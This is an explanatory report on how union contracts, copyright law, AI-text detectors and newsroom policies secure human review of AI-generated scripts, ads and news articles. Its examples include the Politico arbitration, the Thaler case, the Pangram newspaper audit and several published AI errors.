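The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the American screenwriters' union, won its first AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike (DLA Piper, 2023). Under the agreement, an AI system isn't a writer, and AI-generated text is neither literary material nor source material, categories that help determine writers' credit and pay. A studio must tell a writer if any material it provides contains AI-generated text. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it.

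Suppose a producer has a model draft the thriller and then hires a screenwriter to improve it. Without these rules, the producer could call the job a rewrite, which pays less than an original screenplay. Under the agreement, the studio has to pay and credit the screenwriter as if the AI draft didn't exist. This removes much of the financial reason to start with an AI draft. The agreement doesn't require anyone to check whether the script copies a novel.

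The successor agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030, a year longer than usual. According to the WGA's summary, it preserves all the 2023 protections. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI. The main addition, set out in the WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026), requires studios to notify the union if they sell an unaffiliated company a licence to train AI on writers' scripts. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment, but the clause gives it no right to block the deal or receive a share of the money.

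The duty to notify applies only to licences for commercial systems that the public can use and that create new outputs. A studio that trained an in-house model on its own scripts wouldn't have to give notice, although the union could ask about it at one of the two meetings it is entitled to each year. The union's summary describes the new requirements as covering finished films and programmes, but the clause mentions only "literary material". A studio could try to exploit this difference, because the clause prevails over the summary.

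The studios were reluctant to agree to any of this. In 2023, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for them, rejected the union's first AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. It argued that writers wanted to use AI without changing how credits work, and that this was complicated because AI-generated material can't be copyrighted. The objection has some force because a studio might pay for a whole screenplay but own the copyright in only part of it.

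### Consent and pay for performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, relies mainly on consent and pay. Its members approved a new four-year agreement with studios and streaming services in 2026, with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports extensive changes to the rules on two kinds of digital replica. Studios make an employment-based replica with the performer's participation during a job, and an independently created one from existing material such as old footage. Since 2023, studios have generally needed the performer's consent to use either kind. If a studio uses an employment-based replica for scenes in the production it hired the actor for, it pays for the days the actor would have worked.

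The new agreement also adds to the rules on synthetic performers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. RedShark News, citing Variety, reports that a producer must show "significant additional value" before using one in place of an actor. Union leaders expect this test, backed by arbitration, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, but an arbitrator may interpret "significant" more loosely.

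The sofa advertisement would come under a separate commercials contract that the union negotiated in 2025. According to SAG-AFTRA, if the furniture chain used a digital twin of a well-known actress to generate a performance, it would need her informed consent and would owe one and a half times the session fee, plus the usual holding and use fees. The union says the contract also removes the economic advantage of using an invented presenter. These terms may influence an advertiser more than New York's $1,000 penalty, because they apply to every ad and don't depend on anyone catching a missing notice. But they bind only companies that have signed the contract, and the furniture chain could hire an agency that hasn't.

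Consent also isn't human review. The actress might agree to the replica and never see the script in which it says that the sofa relieves back pain.

### The Politico arbitration

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, have tested a contract clause that requires human oversight. Their union, the PEN Guild, which also represents staff at Politico's sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024.

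Politico's union contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Another clause, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*, required that any AI used to "supplement or assist" in newsgathering, including collecting and organising information, meet Politico's standards of journalistic ethics "and involve human oversight".

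The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries put AI-generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Report Builder, developed with Capitol AI and launched in March 2025, let paying subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's archive. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) lists some of the errors the union alleged. A live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars. Report Builder described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law, and generated fictitious lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist.

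At the hearing on 11 July 2025, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, argued that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom". Product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its reports, so in his view the newsroom's standards didn't apply. "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article," he said, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. He had a point, since editors can't read a report in advance when a subscriber orders it on demand. But his argument is partly circular, because it uses the lack of review to justify not reviewing. The reports also carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists' work.

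The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025, finding that Politico had breached its duties of notice and human oversight, according to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that the live summaries had appeared near the top of the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system, and that Politico hadn't corrected their errors. The 500-word reports had no editorial review despite "glaring errors". He accepted that AI wins if accuracy and accountability are sacrificed for speed. But if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

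Politico then negotiated a remedy with the union, agreeing in May 2026 to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. These accounts come from the union, which won the dispute, and contain at least one error. The union dates its first grievances over both products to August 2024, seven months before Report Builder existed.

The ruling shows that a contract can force a publisher to withdraw an unreviewed product, which no ethical code discussed here can do by itself. But the process was slow. The decision came 15 months after the convention, and Report Builder was more than a year old when Politico agreed to close it. The case was also relatively easy, because nobody had reviewed either product's output before publication. The clause doesn't define how much oversight is enough, so the arbitrator would have had to decide that if an editor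 had spent five seconds approving each live summary or had regularly spot-checked Report Builder's output. The union calls the decision a precedent, but other arbitrators can interpret other contracts differently.

### Why employers prefer policies to contracts

The New York Times' editorial principles forbid the use of generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. But CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that management is reluctant to put the same rule in its union contract because it wants flexibility as the technology changes. Tyson Evans, chief product and brand officer at the investigative outlet ProPublica, is likewise wary of making promises in a multiyear contract because he thinks it is "too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up."

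This objection is reasonable for rules about particular tools, which could be out of date long before a contract expires. It is weaker against a rule that a person must review whatever the newsroom publishes, since that rule can stay the same when the software changes. A publisher might one day have good evidence that some AI-generated items are safe to publish unread. The two sides are arguing about whether it could then change the rule on its own, as it could with its own policy, or would need the union to agree to change the contract.

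Politico's leaders expressed a similar concern after losing. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints a statement in which the chief executive and the global editor-in-chief promised to respect the decision but warned that "we must adapt quickly" as technology companies compete for their readers.

Contracts also protect only some newsrooms. McClatchy uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' stories. At its Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these articles carry the reporter's name and a note that AI helped produce them. At the Sacramento Bee, where a contract with AI provisions took effect in February 2026, reporters withhold their names, and the editor's name appears in the byline instead. Because the company and the tool are the same, the difference probably comes from the contract.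 Only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited in CJR's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

Even a unionised newsroom may protect writing from AI better than it protects checking. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the Seattle Times has agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories. The union complains that copy editors have no such protection, although they are among the people most likely to catch a mistake.

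### What American copyright covers

Copyright gives companies a different reason to involve people, because American law doesn't protect work made entirely by a machine. The leading case is Thaler v. Perlmutter. In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". His application named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The US Copyright Office refused to register it.

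In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out that the Copyright Act doesn't define "author". The court inferred that an author must be human because the Act contains rules that make little sense for a machine. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to the author's heirs. Thaler objected that the law already treats companies as authors of works their employees create. The court replied that a person still has to create such a work before the law can credit it to the employer.

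The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. This leaves the appeals court's decision in place but doesn't endorse it, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) says they also passed up a chance to clarify the position of works that are largely, but not entirely, AI-generated. Thaler's case could hardly have settled that question, because he had told the Copyright Office that no human took part. He later argued that building and using the machine made him the author, but the appeals court refused to consider this because he had raised it too late.

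In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that using AI as a tool doesn't remove a person's copyright in what that person created. Copyright can cover human writing that remains visible in an AI's output, a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, and creative changes to that material. It doesn't cover expression over which a person had too little control. The Office decides case by case, and courts may disagree with it.

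The Copyright Office thinks prompts alone don't give users enough control, at least with the tools generally available at the time. Its example is a detailed prompt for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system filled those in, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. In the Office's view, revising the prompt many times doesn't help, because the user is still asking the system for another attempt. Photographers also leave much to chance and still get copyright, but the Office reasons that they control much more directly how the picture comes about.

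### The thriller script at different degrees of human input

A screenwriter who asks a model to write the second act of a thriller could have anything from no copyright to full copyright in that act. The table below applies the Copyright Office's approach.

| What the screenwriter does | What copyright probably covers |
|---|---|
| Writes a one-line prompt and keeps the result | Nothing in the second act |
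| Revises the prompt 40 times and keeps the best version | Still nothing in the second act |
| Chooses 12 of 60 generated scenes and puts them in a new order | The selection and order, but not the wording of each scene |
| Rewrites half of the generated dialogue | The rewritten dialogue |
| Writes a full draft and has the model polish it | The screenwriter's own expression that remains in the polished version |
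| Uses AI only to suggest ideas, then writes every line | The whole act |

Copyright protects original expression, not effort. The result in the second row may therefore seem unfair, since 40 revisions could take longer than writing a scene. In the third row, the screenwriter gets only thin protection, because a rival could reuse the wording of a single scene without copying the order of all 12.

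A studio can tolerate some gaps in copyright protection. Even if copyright doesn't cover the wording of the script's second act, it would normally cover the performances, camerawork and editing that people contribute to the film. The gap matters more if somebody wants to turn the script into a novel or a stage play, because the studio would then be selling mostly the words.

The screenwriters' contract and copyright law can treat the same script differently. If a studio supplies an AI-generated draft and the screenwriter leaves half the dialogue unchanged, the contract prevents the studio from using the AI's contribution to reduce the writer's credit, but copyright would still not protect that half.

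The Copyright Office relies largely on applicants to disclose AI-generated material. If the screenwriter doesn't tell the studio which lines the model wrote, the studio could unknowingly register more than it is entitled to. If the studio later sues somebody for copying the script, the defendant has a strong motive to ask for the drafts and chat records, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it. A studio that expects to defend its scripts in court therefore has good reason to record who wrote what. This record would give more information than the EU's Code of Practice requires, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the lines.

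### Checking, controlling and answering for content

When a company says that a person was involved in AI-generated work, it may mean that the person checked the work for errors, controlled how it expresses its ideas, or took responsibility for it. A person can do one of these without doing the others.

| Case | Checked for errors? | Controlled the expression? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
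| An editor verifies every fact in the Tucson summary and changes nothing | Yes | No | The publisher |
| A screenwriter rewrites the whole AI draft of a thriller | Not necessarily | Yes | The studio |
| Politico publishes live summaries without editing | No | No | Politico |
| A climate scientist rewrites and fact-checks an AI draft, then publishes it | Yes | Yes | The scientist |

The Tucson editor's check could qualify the summary for the EU's exemption from labelling if someone also held editorial responsibility. But an editor who finds nothing to change adds no expression of their own, so the publisher probably has no American copyright in the summary's wording, and a rival could copy it word for word. Rewriting the summary would give the publisher a better claim to copyright, even if the editor introduced an error, such as changing the vote from 6–0 to 5–1.

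A 2024 union contract at the American publisher Ziff Davis requires people with editing responsibilities to direct and review any AI-generated content, according to Nieman Lab. Directing the content doesn't necessarily mean controlling it in copyright terms, because an editor who only writes the prompt controls very little. The contract also doesn't limit which tasks AI can do, so a model could draft a whole article as long as an editor asked for it and reviewed it.

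Journalists who withhold their names are refusing to answer for content they don't control. NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) describes such a protest over an AI tool at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier. Removing a byline protects the reporter's reputation and may warn attentive readers, but it doesn't correct the article. The publisher can still run the article and remains responsible for it.

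Copyright doesn't encourage fact-checking, because it protects a person's false sentences as fully as true ones. The incentive it gives companies to use human writers also varies widely by industry. A film can earn money for decades, so its studio stands to lose a lot if others can freely reuse the script. A news summary loses most of its value within a day or two, and copyright never protected the facts in it anyway. A furniture chain might not mind if people copied its advertisement, as long as they still bought its furniture.

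## Whether stated policies are followed: audits, detectors and published failures

Readers can't see whether a newspaper's journalists follow its published AI policy. Researchers have tried to find out by running the newspapers' articles through software that estimates whether AI wrote them. This can show roughly how much AI-generated text newspapers publish, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether anyone reviewed that text.

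### The audit of American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled about 9% of them as at least partly AI-generated (5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed). Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, but the team has published links to the articles so others can repeat the test.

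Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles from papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% from larger ones. A few heavy users account for much of this gap. Pangram flagged 2.9% of articles at the median small paper, not far above the 1.8% at the median large one. Weather reports had the highest rate, at about 28%, and articles about war had one of the lowest, at 4.3%.

The pattern was different at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, where Pangram flagged 0.71% of news articles but 4.56% of opinion pieces, 6.4 times the rate. It rarely flagged veteran columnists. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram classed about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, so the writers could have used AI for anything from smoothing sentences to drafting whole paragraphs.

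A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a smaller check, putting a month of guest columns from the same three papers through Pangram. It rated 10 of the 310 columns as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated, or 16% altogether. The 2025 figure also covered staff columnists, who rarely use AI, so the higher rate doesn't mean that AI use has more than tripled. Both checks covered only newspaper text, so their rates can't be applied to advertisements or books.

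### What the newspapers disclosed

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a notice about AI in only seven. They also report that 94% of the publishers didn't disclose AI use, but that figure refers to the newspapers' policies, not to whether they labelled the articles. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had one banning it, and 186 had none.

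At most 14 of these newspapers could therefore have broken a public rule on AI. The others had no public rules, although some may have unpublished ones. At most small American papers, the problem seems to be the lack of a stated policy rather than journalists ignoring one.

The researchers also tracked ten reporters whose recent work Pangram had flagged at least three times. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but about 40% of those from 2025. None of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers. Because the researchers selected heavy users, the 40% isn't typical of journalists.

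### False claims in flagged articles

Russell and colleagues then checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found hallucinated claims in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. That is a ratio of 8.2, though with samples this small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. One newspaper said it prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week. Another newspaper's report of a commissioners' meeting contained quotations that don't appear in the transcript.

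The audit can't show whether human review would have prevented most of these errors, because the researchers saw only published articles and didn't know which of them an editor had checked. The 41% could be the error rate of unreviewed drafts, or the rate that remained after editors had corrected many other errors.

The researchers also checked only articles that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated. This may have excluded the articles that editors changed most, because an editor who rewrites half of an AI draft may turn it into a mixed article. The fully AI-generated articles come disproportionately from certain papers and subjects, where human-written articles might contain more errors too. A randomised trial, in which an editor reviewed only some of the drafts before publication, would avoid these problems, but few newspapers would allow it.

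### Can people recognise AI content?

Editors who enforce a ban on AI writing may not be able to recognise it by reading. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people, on average, don't distinguish AI-generated content from human-made content reliably better than chance. Accuracy varied by medium and was clearly above 50% in all three results for voices, three of seven for images, and two of 24 for text.

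Ramos's method may make people look somewhat worse at detecting AI text than they are. It bases the margin of error on the number of people in a study, not the number of judgements they made, so a small study can rarely show that people beat chance. For example, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but by this method their result doesn't count as clearly above 50%. Russell and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. A newspaper that suspects a submission is AI-generated might therefore benefit from showing it to the colleague who uses AI most for writing.

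Suspicion also seems to help people detect AI. In one very small study, people who knew they might be chatting with an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been warned. Editors who have no reason to suspect a writer are more like the unwarned group.

### What detection software gets wrong

Software is much better than most people at telling purely human text from purely AI-generated text. Pangram flagged five (0.1%) of the 5,029 opinion pieces in the audit that the three national papers published before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged in the main audit would be false alarms. But detectors don't always agree. When the researchers ran 500 of the articles Pangram had labelled AI-generated through a rival detector, GPTZero, it classed 108 as human-written.

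The harder case is text that a person wrote and an AI polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on peer reviews, the reports in which academics assess one another's papers. They started with reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without ChatGPT. They then had AI models improve the grammar and flow of these reviews without changing their content, and write other reviews from scratch.

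| Type of review | Pangram labels it AI-generated | GPTZero labels it AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |

Machine translation of human reviews led to similar mistakes, but lighter corrections like those of the grammar checker Grammarly didn't. The reviews were about 350 words long, and Saha and colleagues warn against applying the rates to longer documents.

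These mistakes matter less for the newspaper audit than for individual writers, since a freelancer can lose work over a single wrong label. In the audit, even if journalists had polished half of all the articles with AI, an error rate of 3.1% would account for only about 1.6 percentage points of the 5.2% of articles that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated.

### Codes that ban AI writing but allow polishing

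Suppose a newspaper's code lets writers polish columns with AI but not have AI write them. An opinion editor receives 1,000 columns, of which 500 were polished with AI and 20 were written by it. At the rates measured in the peer review study, the detector Pangram would flag all or nearly all of the 20 AI-written columns and about 16 of the polished ones. More than four in ten of the flagged columns would have followed the code. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce such a policy with detectors.

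A total ban avoids this injustice, because a polished column breaks the rule too. But detectors may label many polished columns human-written, so writers who ignore the ban will often go undetected. The ban also prohibits uses that do readers little harm.

Writers may not know whether their use of AI is allowed. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked to polish a review can add new content, especially if the user uploads the paper under review or doesn't tell the model to preserve the content. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, told Albergotti that he had based a Washington Post column on his own thinking and used ChatGPT "to refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. Pangram rated the column 100% AI. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that they haven't created or manipulated a submission with AI, but it didn't comment on the column. Schnell, who comes from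 Venezuela, pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against people whose first language isn't English.

A detector's flag is more useful as a reason to ask questions than as proof. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters keep a log of how they use AI and that outside contributors disclose any AI use when they submit an article. Contributors can lie, but an editor can ask for early drafts, interview notes and the phone numbers of people quoted, which also help the editor check whether the article is true.

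### Disputes over opinion pieces

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Readers suspected that he had used AI. Druckenmiller confirmed this and compared AI to a calculator, but denied that it had written the whole piece. Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, defended the column, arguing that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it.

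The Journal said that Druckenmiller had broken no policy, and it didn't add a notice for readers, according to *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026). *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the newspaper's journalists and their union worried about the precedent.

Other papers have treated similar columns very differently, and their rules explain the outcomes better than the amount of AI does. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI scandals for Press Gazette, a trade publication. The list includes a Financial Times column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who had used AI to condense a longer draft. The FT, which bans AI from the writing process, added a note at the top. The Sydney Morning Herald removed a column by Cath Ellis, an academic who had given an AI 40,000 words of her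 own material to work from. Pangram rated Druckenmiller's column 100% AI and Hausmann's 79%, so the paper that defended its writer may have published the piece with the most AI text.

The best argument for the Journal's position is that opinion pages have never required famous people to write their own columns. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) points out that junior staff and public relations firms have long written them. Helen Jung of the Oregonian, who opposes letting AI draft a column or supply its argument, admits that this practice makes it hard to stop ordinary contributors from polishing their work with AI. Many papers are therefore inconsistent, but they could also fix this by disclosing ghostwriters.

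Jung's comments come from *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. The article summarises an inquiry in which Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 American newspapers whether they would follow the Journal. None of those who replied said they would, although editors who quietly accept AI columns may have been less likely to reply. The Denver Post screens submissions with a detector, but its opinion editor is certain that the paper has still unknowingly published AI-written material.

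### Five published failures

The New York Times requires human guidance and review when its newsroom uses AI. On 14 April 2026 it published an article that falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't compared it with the speech. A reader questioned the quotation on social media the next day, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The Times corrected the quotation on 1 May, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* records, and admitted in a note that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

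The Australian news site Crikey bans AI, but its editors hadn't sent the ban to Jo Tarnawsky, a contributor who wrote a series of four articles for it in early 2026. They also had no reliable way to catch a breach before publication. A professor of AI complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of one article. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve the phrasing. Crikey removed all four articles. Tobitt mentions no factual errors in them, so this was a harsh penalty for a writer who may not have known the rule.

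New contributors to the magazine Wired should generally get a fact-check and an edit by a senior editor, but Wired published a feature by "Margaux Blanchard" in May 2025 without either. The magazine became suspicious when the supposed freelancer made an unusual payment request. It removed the story and later called it an AI fabrication. Press Gazette investigated after another editor received a strange pitch from Blanchard, and several other publications also removed articles. Business Insider later removed 38 essays over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true.

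In 2025, King Features, a company owned by Hearst, sold newspapers a summer supplement that recommended books that don't exist. King Features had a strict policy against AI-generated content, but a freelancer had used AI without telling the company. The Chicago Sun-Times printed the supplement without any review by its editorial staff and without telling readers that another company had produced it. The error was discovered only after publication. King Features stopped working with the freelancer, and the Sun-Times now requires editorial content it buys from other companies to meet its own standards.

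In each of these cases somebody skipped a check or had none to make, but the Sacramento Bee published an error that its reviewers had missed. The paper used McClatchy's AI tool to produce a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The original story's reporters reviewed the new version before publication, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Bergens Tidende relies on the same arrangement and reports good results, so knowing the story helps but doesn't guarantee a good review. The Bee later removed the sentence without a correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. McClatchy says only that an editor found the attribution unclear.

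### Checking for AI before publication

*Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) describes Made by Humans, Press Gazette's tool for publishers, which combines Pangram with other detectors and checks text, images, video and audio. Publishers can build it into their editing software so that editors see a warning before they publish anything that shows signs of AI. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said that their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette is promoting its own product, but the Denver Post's experience suggests that publishers do need such a tool.

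The tool might well have flagged the "Margaux Blanchard" feature. It would probably have missed the single Poilievre quotation in a reporter's article, because Pangram is less reliable on short passages. No editor reviewed the Sun-Times supplement, so there may have been nobody to see a warning. Since the tool uses Pangram, it will also sometimes flag writers who only polished their work.

Checking a writer's identity may catch some frauds that software misses. The journal Science published an article by somebody impersonating a real freelance journalist, and discovered this only three months later. Its editors had communicated with the impostor only by email. The Ottawa Citizen, which had published three opinion pieces by a writer who doesn't seem to exist, now requires new opinion contributors to meet a staff journalist in person. That rule should stop most invented authors, but it wouldn't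 have helped Crikey, whose contributor was real.

### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Tobitt's list can't show how often AI policies fail, because it leaves out articles where nothing went wrong or nobody noticed the problem. When an editor rejects a fake column, it seldom makes the news. The list is also full of famous titles, since more people read them closely and other journalists report on their mistakes. In the newspaper audit, AI-generated text was more common at small papers, where an invented quotation could easily stay online for years.

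In a few cases, the total number of pieces is known. The technology site CNET published 77 articles with an AI tool from November 2022. Its editors wrote the outlines, then edited and expanded the drafts. After someone found errors in one article, CNET checked them all and corrected 41, or 53%, although it said only a small number needed substantial changes. According to CJR, 15 of 53 posts in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor, contained fabricated quotations. In both cases, people counted the errors because they had already found some, so these rates are probably much higher than average.

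In the audit, Pangram labelled about 9,800 articles fully AI-generated. If 41% of them contained a false claim, as in the hand-checked sample, that would be roughly 4,000 articles in one summer, far more than the number of cases on Tobitt's list, which covers several years. By the same calculation, about 8,500 human-written articles would also have contained a false claim, a larger number because the audit included many more human-written articles.
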